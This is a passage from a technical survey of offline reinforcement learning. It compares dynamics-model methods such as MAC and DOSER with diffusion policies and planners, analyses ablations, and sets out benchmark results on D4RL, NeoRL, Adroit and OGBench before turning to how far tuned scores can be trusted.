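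Step 2 would be slow with an ordinary flow policy, because 8 candidates with 10 flow steps each take 80 network evaluations for every imagined chunk. Park and colleagues train a second network to imitate the flow policy's output in one step, as flow Q-learning does, which reduces the 80 evaluations to 8. Training on a single task still takes 3.1 hours, compared with 1.4 hours for their version of MOPO. Choosing an action takes 2.5 milliseconds, compared with 1.8 for MOPO.

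### How long should a chunk be?

Park and colleagues trained dynamics models with chunk lengths of 1, 5, 10 and 25 and measured their errors along a 100-step recorded trajectory of a robot arm solving a button puzzle. The one-step model's error diverged, and longer chunks reduced it substantially. They then trained MAC with each length on two cube-rearranging tasks. Without chunking (n = 1), MAC partly solved the two-cube task and never solved the eight-cube task. Performance dropped again when the chunks were too long.

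This comparison fixed the number of chunks per rollout at 10, so longer chunks also meant longer rollouts, from 10 steps at n = 1 to 250 at n = 25. A further experiment held rollout length fixed. Chunks of 1 and 5 gave larger model errors and lower scores than chunks of 10. Chunks of 25 had the smallest model error but did not score better. Park and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the number of possible chunks, which grows exponentially with length and makes both the generative policy and the critic harder to learn.

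### A flow policy in place of the uncertainty penalty

MAC relies on its flow policy to propose only action chunks that resemble recorded ones, so the model seldom has to predict the outcome of an unfamiliar chunk. It uses no ensemble and no uncertainty penalty. Park and colleagues tested this design by replacing parts of the method. The table gives success rates in per cent on one task from each of five environments.

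| Task | Full MAC | Gradient-based extraction | Gaussian policy | One-step policy without imitation of the flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cube | 100 | 77 | 2 | 2 |
| Two cubes | 50 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Scene with several objects | 100 | 40 | 0 | 5 |
| 3×3 puzzle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4×4 puzzle | 85 | 23 | 0 | 15 |

The Gaussian policy fails almost everywhere. It already had trouble representing two distinct good choices, and action chunks make this much worse. Suppose a driver passes an obstacle by steering near +0.8 for ten steps or near −0.8 for ten steps. A Gaussian that treats the ten steps as independent puts each of them near +0.8 only 18% of the time. Fewer than one sampled chunk in ten million stays near the same value for all ten steps, so best-of-N selection almost never has a good chunk to choose. Park and colleagues did not retune this version, but tuning is unlikely to explain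 such a large gap.

The last column has a similar explanation. Flow training pairs each recorded chunk with random noise, so at the start of the path the network can predict only the direction to the average chunk. A policy that takes a single step from there lands on that average, which is in the middle of the gap. The network that imitates the finished ten-step flow avoids this.

The gradient-based version, which trains its policy as flow Q-learning does, succeeded in 2% of attempts with two cubes. Model-free flow Q-learning succeeded in 36% of attempts at what appears to be the same task, so the dynamics model seems to have made things worse here. A plausible reason is that following the critic's gradient leads the policy to unfamiliar action chunks, the model mispredicts their outcomes, and the errors enter the critic's training targets. Park and colleagues did not measure these effects,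 and the critic's larger input may also have contributed.

Best-of-N selection limits how far each choice can depart from the flow policy, but this limit weakens over a rollout. With 8 candidates, selection can make a single chunk at most 8 times as likely as it is under the flow policy, but it can make a sequence of ten chunks up to 8¹⁰, or about a billion, times as likely. A rollout made of familiar choices can therefore still end in a state that the data hardly covers, where no penalty applies and both the flow policy and the model have to extrapolate.

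Selection also requires enough candidates to include a good action chunk. On the 4×5 puzzle, where the data branches into about 20 possible actions, Park and colleagues had to raise the number of training candidates from 8 to 32. If the branches are equally likely, 8 candidates include the right one 34% of the time and 32 include it 81% of the time.

MAC avoids the tuned penalty and most of the compounding error of earlier model-based methods, but it still depends on a network being able to learn the physics. It succeeded in 99% of attempts at the 4×5 puzzle but in none in the largest maze for a simulated humanoid. Park and colleagues attribute this failure to the humanoid's contacts with the ground, which cause abrupt changes that are hard to model.

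### Flagging unfamiliar actions by their denoising error

MAC never tries actions outside the data. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces DOSER, which aims to allow some of them. It uses a diffusion model to detect unfamiliar actions and a dynamics model to evaluate them. Its policy is an ordinary Gaussian policy.

To test an action, DOSER adds noise to it, lets a diffusion model trained on the data remove the noise in a single step, and measures the distance between the result and the original action:

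error(s, a) = ‖a − denoised(a + σε, s)‖

It flags the action if this error exceeds a chosen percentile of the errors on the recorded actions. A second diffusion model, trained on recorded states, tests states in the same way.

The steering example, with its clusters at +0.8 and −0.8, shows why this test works and when it fails. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, an ideal denoiser returns a recorded action to within about 0.06 of its original value, but moves the action 0, which lies in the gap, about 0.65 towards one of the clusters. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, it mostly obscures which cluster an action came from, so the denoiser moves everything towards the middle. The typical error is then 0.67 for a recorded action and only 0.21 for the action in the gap, so the test ranks them the wrong way round. DOSER draws the noise level at random, usually near 0.5, where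 the test still works in this example, but occasionally much higher.

The percentile also matters. DOSER uses the 99th percentile for most datasets and the 80th for the medium-expert data of HalfCheetah and Hopper. At the 80th, a policy that copied the data perfectly would still have a fifth of its actions flagged.

### How well does the detector work?

Wang and colleagues compared the diffusion-model detector with three alternatives in a one-dimensional task. The agent moves between −10 and 10 in steps of at most 1 and gets more reward the closer it is to 0. They made two datasets of 500,000 transitions each by adding noise to the best action, at most 0.05 in one dataset and at most 0.5 in the other. The alternatives were the disagreement among five dynamics models, the spread of a critic's outputs when random units are switched off (dropout), and the reconstruction error of a variational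 autoencoder, the kind of generative model used in BCQ. On maps of the whole state-action space, the diffusion model separated familiar from unfamiliar pairs cleanly, and the autoencoder was second best. The five dynamics models often rated unfamiliar pairs as familiar, and dropout was also unreliable.

The ensemble's result is less damaging than it looks. The five networks may agree far from the data because they have all correctly learned the task's physics, which is close to adding a step to a position. Disagreement measures uncertainty about an action's outcome, while denoising error measures the action's distance from the data, and a method needs both to keep good unseen actions. The test is also easy for the autoencoder, because each state has essentially one cluster of actions and diffusion models are better mainly when there are several.

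Wang and colleagues added random noise to 5,000 recorded actions from D4RL and counted how many the detector flagged at the 99th percentile.

| Standard deviation of the added noise | Changed actions flagged | Unchanged actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58% | 0.9% |
| 1.0 | 97% | 0.9% |
| 5.0 | 100% | 0.9% |

In these tasks each component of an action lies between −1 and 1, so noise of 5 mostly produces actions outside this range. The noise in the first row is closer to the small departures a policy makes as it improves, and there the detector misses two in five.

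### Rewarding some unseen actions

When the policy proposes a flagged action, DOSER uses its dynamics model to predict the state that action leads to. It also samples ten actions from the diffusion model, picks the one the critic rates highest, and predicts the state that one leads to. DOSER counts the flagged action as beneficial if its predicted state looks familiar and has at least as high a value as the sampled action's predicted state. Otherwise, it counts the flagged action as harmful.

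The critic's loss then has three parts:

- The usual Bellman error on recorded transitions, with next actions drawn from the behaviour model instead of the policy.
- A penalty that pulls the value of harmful actions down to the lowest possible return, which is −366 for HalfCheetah.
- A bonus that pulls the value of beneficial actions towards 0.9 × (Q of the best supported action + the gain in next-state value).

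Suppose the best supported action has a value of 100 and leads to a state worth 98, while a flagged action leads to a familiar state worth 105. The target for the flagged action is 0.9 × (100 + 7) = 96.3, so the policy still chooses the supported one. The bonus is cautious, because the policy chooses the flagged action only if the gain in next-state value exceeds 11.1. The rule compares only the next states and ignores the immediate reward, so an action that wastes a lot of energy on the way to a good state can count as beneficial.

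On the nine locomotion datasets, DOSER averaged 93.2, against 88.0 for Diffusion-QL and 93.0 for the best method in the comparison that uses no diffusion model. With only the detector and the same penalty for every flagged action, DOSER averaged 91.6. Using the dynamics model to spare the beneficial actions raised the average to 92.1, and adding the bonus raised it to 93.2, so the dynamics model accounts for 1.6 points. It might matter more on poor data, where there is more to gain outside the support. DOSER scored 31.2 on Hopper's random data, where IQL scored 7.9, but Wang and colleagues did not run the versions without the model there, and DOSER scored only 3.5 on Walker2d's random data.

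### Can the dynamics model judge the actions it never saw?

DOSER uses its dynamics model on exactly the actions that its detector flags as unlike the data. The theory addresses this by assuming that the model's error is below some constant at every state and action, including those not in the data, and then bounds the loss in return in terms of that constant.

The check on the predicted state does not solve the problem either, because it catches only errors that lead to strange-looking states. If the model wrongly predicts that a car taking the bend at 90 km/h stays on the road, the predicted state is an ordinary one further along the road. That state may have a high value because the car got there sooner, in which case DOSER would reward the action.

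Wang and colleagues tested the model in two ways, both on HalfCheetah. First they replaced it with versions saved after 10,000 and 20,000 of its 100,000 training steps. Scores fell, and on the medium-replay data they could fall below those of the version that treats all flagged actions alike. Wang and colleagues infer that the finished model has learned enough to generalise to moderately unfamiliar actions. The result shows that an undertrained model can be worse than none, but a model can improve with training and still be wrong about the flagged actions.

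In the second test, they trained five dynamics models and counted a flagged action as harmful whenever the five disagreed more than they did on 99% of the data. This rejected fewer than 5% of actions and did not improve the score. One possible reason is that the predictions were good. Another, which Wang and colleagues also raise, is that five networks are too few to reveal the uncertainty, and they might share the same mistake. Comparing the predictions for flagged actions with the simulator, as Lu, Ball and colleagues did for rollouts that exploit a model, would show which explanation is right. The test also used HalfCheetah, where mistakes matter least because episodes never end early.

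### A diffusion model as the dynamics model

The third kind of combination uses the generative model to predict future states and rewards. In *Diffusion World Model*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) train a diffusion model that takes a state, an action and a desired return, and generates the next seven states along with the rewards. A one-step model would need seven calls to do this, with each call after the first starting from the state predicted by the previous one.

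They use these predictions for value expansion, which trains the critic on the same kind of multi-step target as NEUBAY. The target adds the predicted rewards to the critic's discounted estimate at the last state. The first state and action come from the data, and the diffusion model generates the rewards and the last state. The resulting policy is an ordinary network that chooses actions without the diffusion model, and the method ran 4.6 times faster than Decision Diffuser.

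Ding and colleagues attached their model to three existing algorithms and compared it with a one-step model. TD3+BC is an actor-critic algorithm that penalises its policy for choosing actions that differ from the recorded ones. The last row uses a MOPO-style penalty on the predicted reward. Scores are averages over nine D4RL locomotion datasets, multiplied by 100 to match the usual scale.

| Algorithm | No dynamics model | One-step model | Diffusion model |
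|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 69.3 | 36.8 | 67.9 |
| IQL | 60.1 | 43.2 | 64.1 |
| Penalised rewards | not applicable | 53.7 | 61.0 |

Averaged over the three rows, the diffusion model scored 44% higher than the one-step model. But TD3+BC had lost almost half its score with the one-step model, and the diffusion model only recovered what was lost. IQL gained four points. The one-step baselines are also weak. MOBILE, another method that relies on one-step models, averages 96.7 on the same nine datasets in its published results. The comparison supports only the narrower claim that a diffusion model is much safer than a one-step model for this particular way of using predictions.

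Ding and colleagues also varied the number of predicted steps. With the one-step model, scores mostly peaked at one or two steps and then dropped. With diffusion models trained on longer sequences, scores stayed roughly level up to 31 steps. Replacing the diffusion model with a Transformer, which predicts one step at a time, lowered the TD3+BC version's score from 67.9 to 44.2.

Part of this stability comes from giving the model only the first action, so that it generates what the data-collecting policy would probably have done next. It never has to predict the effects of the new policy's later actions, which is the hardest part of dynamics modelling. However, the rewards it generates reflect the old behaviour, so they don't capture improvements in the new policy's second or third action. Ding and colleagues compensate by conditioning the model on returns higher than those in the data, which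 makes the generated futures more optimistic. In a random environment, this would favour lucky trajectories, as it does in Decision Diffuser.

The method therefore removes most of the compounding error of model-based methods but, like the planners, does not separate the environment's dynamics from the behaviour in the dataset. It still bootstraps from Q at the policy's own action in the last state, which may be unfamiliar, so it needs a conservative underlying algorithm.

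### Planning with separate models of actions and physics

*Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (Zhou, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) avoids that confusion by training two diffusion models, one that proposes sequences of actions and one that predicts the states they lead to. Model predictive control means planning several steps ahead, executing the start of the plan and then planning again. At each step, the paper's method, D-MPC, samples N action sequences, predicts the resulting states, scores the results with a network that estimates future reward, and executes the first action of the best sequence.

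D-MPC has a separate dynamics model that can be retrained alone, whereas Diffuser learns states and actions together and can't change one without the other. After simulating a motor defect, Zhou and colleagues adapted D-MPC's dynamics model with a small amount of new data, but Diffuser struggled to adapt. They could also add a new reward to D-MPC's score at test time. They acknowledge, though, that the proposals may contain no suitable action if a new task is very unlike the data.

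D-MPC gains little over Diffuser on locomotion. It scored 46.0, 61.2 and 76.2 on the medium data for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, and Diffuser scored 44.2, 58.5 and 79.7. D-MPC's gain over MBOP, an older planner with one-step models, is larger, especially on Walker2d (76.2 against 41.0).

Zhou and colleagues argue that D-MPC needs no ensemble because diffusion models are expressive enough. An expressive model can represent several possible outcomes that occur in the data, but its expressiveness does not indicate where data is missing, which is the purpose of measuring an ensemble's disagreement. D-MPC's protection against bad predictions comes from its proposals, as in MAC.

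D-MPC's other limitation is its score, which learns from recorded returns without Bellman updates and so can't pass value back from one trajectory to another. Park and colleagues built a flow version of D-MPC that uses nearly the same components as MAC but plans at test time instead of learning values inside the model. On the two-cube task with their largest dataset, it succeeded 37% of the time and MAC 100%. This suggests that learning values inside the model matters as much as good proposals and predictions, although the flow version doesn't test D-MPC itself because it drops the original's Transformer and memory of past states.

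### Improving the policy at test time

Both D-MPC and MAC choose among sampled actions. Deb, Wright and Banerjee (2026), in *Model Predictive Control with Differentiable World Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead adjust the policy's parameters while the robot is running. They first train a policy and critic with ReBRAC, an offline algorithm that keeps its policy near the recorded actions, then train a reward network and a diffusion model of single transitions. At every real state, the method runs the policy through several imagined rollouts, adds up the predicted rewards and the critic's value at the end, and takes gradient steps on the policy's parameters to raise the total. The robot then executes the updated policy's action.

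The gradient has to pass through the dynamics model. Let G_j be the change in the j-th imagined state when ψ changes slightly, and D_j the change in the j-th action. Then

D_j = (∂π/∂s)·G_j + ∂π/∂ψ

G_(j+1) = (∂f/∂s)·G_j + (∂f/∂a)·D_j

where f is the dynamics model and G_0 = 0. Take a ball at position 1 whose next position is s + a, and a policy a = ψs with ψ = 0.5. Then D_0 = 1 and G_1 = 1. The ball is now at 1.5, so D_1 = 0.5 × 1 + 1.5 = 2 and G_2 = 3, meaning that raising ψ by 0.01 moves the ball's second position by about 0.03. The method thus depends on the model's slopes as well as its predictions, and errors in the slopes compound too. Training on recorded transitions constrains the slopes only where the data varies.

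The objective has no penalty for uncertain predictions. The main restraint is that the search begins from a policy trained to stay near the data, but the updates carry over from one real step to the next, so the policy can keep moving away during an episode. The average score over 18 locomotion datasets still rose from 81.5 to 85.3, with the largest gains on medium-replay data (10.7 points on average, against 1.9 on expert data). Medium-replay data comes from many different policies, which gives a model more variety to learn from, and it leaves the starting policy more room to improve.

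Deb and colleagues report improvements on 16 of the 18 datasets. For the other two, the random data for Hopper and Walker2d, they saw no improvement and list the starting policy's score, so the table can't show whether the updates made the policy worse. On AntMaze the average rose from about 78 to 85. Half of that gain comes from the two large mazes, where scores have standard deviations of 25 to 30 points over ten seeds.

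## Which approach does better on which benchmark?

Dynamics-model methods have the highest averages on D4RL's locomotion tasks, but diffusion policies and planners do much better than they do in the larger AntMaze mazes. MAC, which pairs a dynamics model with a flow policy, usually scores highest on OGBench's manipulation tasks. In OGBench's largest humanoid maze, the top method uses neither a dynamics model nor a generative policy. Published comparisons on Adroit and NeoRL include few or no diffusion results.

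### D4RL locomotion

Published averages for "D4RL locomotion" cover either nine or twelve datasets. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, the NEUBAY paper, includes the three datasets from random policies, which papers on diffusion policies usually leave out. MOBILE averages 80.0 over all twelve datasets and 96.7 over the nine that exclude random policies. Diffusion-QL averages 88 over those nine, which is lower than MOBILE's average on the same datasets, but comparing it with MOBILE's 80.0 would make Diffusion-QL appear better.

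The next table uses the same nine non-random datasets for every method. The scores for dynamics-model methods and for EDAC, a model-free method with many critics, come from the NEUBAY paper. The others come from the papers on Diffusion-QL, DOSER and DPDP. CQL averages 77.5 in the NEUBAY paper and 77.6 in the Diffusion-QL paper, so the scores in these two papers are close for at least one method.

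| Method | Type | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO, retuned | dynamics model | 73.3 | 87.1 | 95.1 | 85.2 |
| LEQ | dynamics model | 83.3 | 89.4 | 106.8 | 93.2 |
| MOBILE | dynamics model | 89.6 | 88.5 | 112.0 | 96.7 |
| NEUBAY | dynamics model | 79.7 | 94.0 | 115.0 | 96.2 |
| VIPO | dynamics model | 93.6 | 95.1 | 113.6 | 100.8 |
| IDQL | diffusion policy | 66.3 | 74.4 | 105.7 | 82.1 |
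| QGPO | diffusion policy | 79.4 | 76.3 | 104.1 | 86.6 |
| Diffusion-QL | diffusion policy | 76.2 | 81.5 | 106.0 | 87.9 |
| Diffusion Veteran | diffusion planner | 72.3 | 74.2 | 104.0 | 83.5 |
| DOSER | diffusion detector and dynamics model | 86.1 | 87.3 | 106.2 | 93.2 |
| EDAC | neither | 86.7 | 83.1 | 110.6 | 93.5 |

The best dynamics-model method leads Diffusion-QL by 13 points. Newer diffusion policies have narrowed that gap. NSAC (Selim et al.) averages 95.7, about the same as MOBILE and NEUBAY and five points below VIPO.

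Most of the gap comes from one robot. Averaging each robot's three datasets gives the following scores.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOBILE | 84.8 | 107.7 | 97.6 |
| VIPO | 89.1 | 110.2 | 103.1 |
| EDAC | 77.8 | 104.4 | 98.1 |
| Diffusion-QL | 65.2 | 101.0 | 97.5 |
| Diffusion Veteran | 63.0 | 95.2 | 92.3 |
| DOSER | 75.6 | 106.6 | 97.3 |

MOBILE and Diffusion-QL are level on Walker2d, and HalfCheetah accounts for about three quarters of MOBILE's overall lead. On HalfCheetah's medium data, behavioural cloning scores 42.6, Diffusion-QL 51.1 and MOBILE 74.6. The recorded behaviour there is mediocre, and the best way to improve on it is apparently to run in a way not found in the data. Leaving the data is also relatively safe, because HalfCheetah episodes never end early. EDAC, which has no dynamics model, scores 65.9 on the same dataset. The table therefore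 favours methods that let the policy leave the data, whether or not they use a dynamics model.

NEUBAY's rank depends heavily on one dataset. It scores 54.2 on Hopper's medium data, where MOBILE and VIPO score about 107. The light uncertainty penalty raised this score to 105.8, which would bring NEUBAY's average over the nine datasets to 102.0, above VIPO's. Choosing the penalty for that dataset alone after seeing the result would be unfair, but the change shows that the order of the top methods means little. Across the 33 datasets that Ni and colleagues tested, NEUBAY has the highest average on seven, and only three of those gains are statistically significant.

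On the random datasets, VIPO averages 32.0, NEUBAY 31.9 and MOBILE 29.7, compared with 14.0 for CQL. Leaving these datasets out of a comparison probably favours diffusion policies, because a diffusion policy that copies a random policy gives the critic few good actions to choose from.

### AntMaze and Maze2D

In AntMaze, dynamics-model methods score about as well as diffusion methods only in the smallest maze. The next table shows the average score over the two datasets for each maze size. ADMPO uses a dynamics model that can predict several steps at once. MOBILE has two published sets of results, one of them all zeros, and the table uses the other.

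| Method | Type | U-maze | Medium maze | Large maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded trajectories | data | 14.9 | 15.5 | 10.6 |
| LEQ | dynamics model | 82.7 | 52.5 | 59.4 |
| ADMPO | dynamics model | 85.1 | 24.0 | 4.2 |
| MOBILE | dynamics model | 48.7 | 33.1 | 4.9 |
| NEUBAY | dynamics model | 70.3 | 16.1 | 0.3 |
| IQL | neither | 74.9 | 70.6 | 43.6 |
| Diffusion-QL, original | diffusion policy | 79.8 | 77.6 | 51.5 |
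| Diffusion-QL, later rerun | diffusion policy | not listed | 85.0 | 76.0 |
| IDQL | diffusion policy | not listed | 84.7 | 65.7 |
| Diffuser | diffusion planner | not listed | 4.4 | 22.3 |
| Diffusion Veteran | diffusion planner | not listed | 88.2 | 78.2 |
| DPDP-ft | planner and policy | not listed | 84.2 | 87.3 |

The NEUBAY paper uses version 2 of these datasets and the original Diffusion-QL paper uses version 0, so small differences between rows mean little. The gap between 0.3 for NEUBAY and 78.2 for Diffusion Veteran is too large to be due to the dataset version.

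Only about one recorded trajectory in seven reaches the goal in the U-maze and medium-maze datasets, and one in ten in the large maze, so a good policy has to combine parts of different trajectories. A dynamics model has more chances to make errors on longer routes, whereas Diffusion Veteran avoids step-by-step prediction and Diffusion-QL learns its values from recorded transitions.

LEQ is an exception among the dynamics-model methods. It trains an actor and critic inside the model using cautious estimates of the return, and in the large AntMaze mazes it beats both IQL and the original Diffusion-QL results. A learned model can therefore be useful in AntMaze, although the rerun of Diffusion-QL is well ahead of LEQ in the medium and large mazes.

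Diffusion planners and diffusion policies score similarly in AntMaze. In Maze2D, the planner leads only in the largest maze, where Diffusion Veteran scores 203.6 and the rerun of Diffusion-QL scores 186.8. The policy is slightly ahead in the two smaller mazes, by 140.6 to 136.6 and 152.0 to 150.7. An and Zhou list no dynamics-model methods on Maze2D. Using a diffusion policy does not by itself ensure a high score, since in their table IDQL averages 79.2 over the three mazes and Diffusion-QL averages 159.8. Both use a diffusion model of the recorded actions, but they train and use their critics differently.

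### Adroit and the kitchen

For Adroit's simulated hand, both families have results only on the pen-turning task. The "cloned" dataset adds data from a policy trained to imitate the human demonstrations.

| Method | Type | Pen, human | Pen, cloned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded trajectories | data | 88.7 | 68.7 |
| Behavioural cloning | imitation | 71.0 | 51.9 |
| ReBRAC | neither | 103.2 | 102.8 |
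| MOPO | dynamics model | 10.7 | 54.6 |
| MOBILE | dynamics model | 30.1 | 69.0 |
| VIPO | dynamics model | 52.6 | 71.1 |
| NEUBAY | dynamics model | 20.8 | 91.3 |
| Diffusion-QL | diffusion policy | 72.8 | 57.3 |
| QGPO | diffusion policy | 73.9 | 54.2 |
| DOSER | diffusion detector and dynamics model | 87.8 | 79.3 |

With only the human demonstrations, all four dynamics-model methods do worse than behavioural cloning. A model trained on twenty-five demonstrations learns little about what happens when the hand moves differently, and a policy trained inside that model will try actions the demonstrations don't contain. The two diffusion policies stay close to the demonstrated actions and score slightly above cloning. Wang and colleagues also report that narrow human data needs strong regularisation, and they gave Diffusion-QL's value term less weight on Adroit. The dynamics-model methods do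 better on the cloned data, where NEUBAY scores 91.3.

ReBRAC, which uses neither a dynamics model nor a generative one, has the best score on both pen datasets. Ni and colleagues describe NEUBAY's 91.3 as an advance on the previous best of 74.1, but that is true only among model-based methods, since ReBRAC scores 102.8 in the same table. The diffusion scores are harder to compare with the others here than on locomotion, because IQL averages 81.0 over the two datasets in the NEUBAY paper and 54.4 in the Diffusion-QL paper, a larger difference than most gaps between the families of methods.

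The tables in the Diffusion-QL and DOSER papers contain no results for Adroit's door and hammer tasks. Most methods in the NEUBAY paper score near zero on these tasks, and the recorded trajectories average between 0.7 and 7.7. A few dynamics-model methods score higher. MOBILE scores 24.0 on the cloned door data, with a standard deviation of 22.8, and NEUBAY scores 14.4 on the cloned hammer data, where the next best method scores 5.0.

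In the kitchen tasks, a robot arm has to complete four subtasks in turn. Diffusion-QL averages 69.0, compared with 53.3 for IQL and 38.4 for behavioural cloning, and Diffusion Veteran later reached 83.8. Comparable scores for dynamics models are missing. The NEUBAY paper, which has the largest collection of dynamics-model scores in this report, has no kitchen results.

### NeoRL

NeoRL uses the same three robots as D4RL locomotion, but its data comes from nearly deterministic policies. Ni and colleagues compare twelve earlier methods on it, none of which is a diffusion policy or planner.

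| Method | Low-quality data | Medium | High | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 33.0 | 58.8 | 76.4 | 56.1 |
| EDAC | 29.9 | 52.5 | 69.8 | 50.7 |
| MOPO | 19.3 | 34.4 | 31.8 | 28.5 |
| MOBILE | 36.6 | 63.7 | 81.9 | 60.7 |
| LEQ | 40.9 | 69.6 | 80.3 | 63.6 |
| NEUBAY | 42.4 | 75.8 | 75.9 | 64.7 |
| VIPO | 52.3 | 74.7 | 92.9 | 73.3 |

MOPO scores 28.5 on this benchmark, half of CQL's score and down from 85.2 on the nine D4RL datasets. Part of the drop may come from tuning, because the D4RL figure is for a retuned version, and narrow data is another plausible cause. The newer dynamics-model methods score much higher, and VIPO leads CQL by 17 points.

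NEUBAY's memory of the episode didn't help on NeoRL. Without it, the agent averaged 66.8, slightly more than the full method's 64.7.

ScorePen is the closest method to diffusion in the comparison. It uses a score-based model, a close relative of diffusion models, to compute the penalty for a dynamics model, and averages 66.9. A diffusion policy might do well on such narrow data because it would rarely produce unfamiliar actions. However, a Gaussian can also represent a nearly deterministic policy, since such a policy acts in one way in each state.

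### OGBench's manipulation tasks

The MAC paper by Park and colleagues has the most direct comparison because it tests both families on the same tasks. Its first set of tasks covers five manipulation environments with five tasks each, and each dataset has a million recorded transitions. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over each environment's tasks.

| Environment | IQL | ReBRAC | IDQL | Flow Q-learning | MOPO | MOBILE | LEQ | MAC |
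|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cube | 83 | 91 | 95 | 96 | 12 | 81 | 0 | 99 |
| Two cubes | 7 | 12 | 15 | 29 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 53 |
| Scene with several objects | 28 | 41 | 46 | 56 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 97 |
| 3×3 puzzle | 9 | 21 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 12 | 10 | 20 |
| 4×4 puzzle | 7 | 14 | 29 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 78 |
| Average | 27 | 36 | 39 | 46 | 8 | 20 | 2 | 69 |

The older dynamics-model methods do poorly here. LEQ, the best of them in AntMaze, scores zero in four of the five environments. MOBILE solves the single-cube tasks 81% of the time but almost never solves the two-cube tasks. A good D4RL score therefore poorly predicts how well a dynamics-model method will do on manipulation.

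One possible reason is that these methods use Gaussian policies, which are poor at fitting data that contains several different ways of acting. But IQL and ReBRAC also use simple policies, and both have higher average scores than MOPO, MOBILE and LEQ. The one-step models also seem to hurt performance, which is consistent with the diverging prediction errors that Park and colleagues measured in the button puzzle.

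MAC outscores flow Q-learning 69 to 46, the strongest published result for combining the two families. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the dynamics model, because MAC also learns from long action chunks, while flow Q-learning updates its critic one step at a time.

### OGBench with up to 100 million transitions

The second set has six much larger tests, most with 100 million transitions. The policy must reach whatever goal it is given at test time, and the hardest tasks take 700 to 3,000 steps and 8 to 20 separate motions. The data consists of undirected activity, such as random sequences of simple motions, so it may contain no trajectory that resembles a solution.

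Three model-free methods are baselines. GC-IQL is IQL with the goal as an extra input. n-SAC+BC adds an imitation term to SAC and sums several recorded rewards before each bootstrap. SHARSA uses a hierarchy of policies and selects among samples from a flow model, so it is a generative method.

| Task | GC-IQL | n-SAC+BC | SHARSA | Diffuser | MOPO | MOBILE | MAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
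| Humanoid, medium maze | 55 | 98 | 95 | 0 | 27 | 23 | 36 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 4 | 82 | 43 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two cubes | 74 | 32 | 95 | 1 | 25 | 15 | 100 |
| Eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 3×3 puzzle | 98 | 91 | 100 | 1 | 19 | 15 | 100 |
| 4×5 puzzle | 20 | 19 | 91 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 99 |

MAC has the highest score, or ties for it, on all four manipulation tasks. It averages 82 on them and SHARSA averages 76, a smaller margin than MAC had over flow Q-learning. Both methods shorten the chain of value updates, but SHARSA does so without a learned dynamics model, so the model adds about six points on average, mostly on the eight-cube task and the 4×5 puzzle. Over all six tests, SHARSA averages 74 and MAC 61, because MAC does badly in the humanoid mazes.

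Diffuser scores 0 or 1 everywhere, and a hierarchical version scores no higher than 2. Park and colleagues suggest that planning without Bellman updates is not enough for such long tasks. But both planners are older designs, and Park and colleagues did not test Diffusion Veteran, the strongest planner on D4RL, or NEUBAY and VIPO, two of the strongest dynamics-model methods there.

### Data with several ways of acting

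Generative policies help most when the data contains several good actions for the same state. OGBench's manipulation data is like this, because a robot making random motions may head for any of several objects from the same position. Switching from IQL to IDQL raises the average from 27 to 39 on the 25 smaller tasks and from 7 to 29 on the 4×4 puzzle.

Generative policies have less to gain on locomotion data. Wang and colleagues attribute Diffusion-QL's gains on medium data to its ability to represent the exploratory behaviour of a half-trained SAC agent. On Hopper's medium data, however, IQL scores 66.3, IDQL 65.4 and Diffusion-QL 90.5. IDQL's more expressive policy brought no gain over IQL, so Diffusion-QL's advantage there probably comes from how it uses its critic.

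### Long horizons and contact

Any method that updates values one step at a time does worse on long tasks, because each update can add an error. Jawaid (2026), in *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking*, calculates how much two remedies reduce the number of updates. If the reward lies T steps away and each update adds an error of at most ε, the total error can reach Tε with one-step updates. One of the remedies, updating over chunks of k actions, lowers this limit to (T/k)ε.

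Jawaid's method, HiQC, also uses a hierarchy, in which a high-level policy picks a subgoal c steps ahead and a low-level flow policy produces action chunks to reach it. The high level needs T/c updates and the low level c/k, so the bound becomes

(T/c + c/k) · ε

which is smallest at c = √(Tk), where it equals 2√(T/k) · ε. For a task of 3,000 steps and chunks of 10 actions, the bound is 3,000ε with one-step updates, 300ε with chunks alone, about 110ε with subgoals alone and about 35ε with both. Jawaid presents this as intuition for the design, because the argument ignores the errors of neural networks and the interaction between the two levels. HiQC has the best overall score among the methods Jawaid compared on nine OGBench tasks, with its largest gains on long navigation tasks such as the giant humanoid maze. It uses no dynamics model.

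A likely cause of MAC's zero score in the humanoid maze is that it computes its targets from predicted states, while HiQC and n-SAC+BC use recorded ones. The number of updates can't explain the score, because MAC's 100-step rollouts carry a value back over 3,000 steps in about 30 updates, roughly as many as HiQC needs.

Contact with the ground, which Park and colleagues blame, can't be the whole explanation, because dynamics models do very well on Hopper and Walker2d, which also depend on foot contact. Those tasks reward every step, so a policy can learn from a short stretch of accurate prediction. In a maze, the only reward may come after hundreds of contacts, and if the model's predictions of the robot go wrong halfway, the policy has nothing to learn from. The humanoid also has a more complicated body. Manipulation involves contact too, but a robot arm spends much of its time moving freely,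 and a ten-step prediction may skip the moment when the gripper touches a cube.

All the scores in this section come from simulators. The physical-robot tests by Abyaneh and colleagues and those with uncertainty-aware world models each cover only one of the two approaches, so neither set of tests shows which does better.

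## How far can the reported scores be trusted?

Most published scores show what a method can reach after its developers tune it in the environment where they report the result. Someone with only a dataset should expect lower scores. How much lower depends on the method, and the main studies of this question tested no diffusion policies or planners.

### Tuning in the real environment

Every method described so far has settings that training does not learn, such as the weight of an uncertainty penalty. Researchers usually choose these settings by training a policy with each combination, running all the policies in the simulator and keeping the combination with the highest return. This is easy in a simulator, but it is the trial and error that offline learning is meant to avoid.

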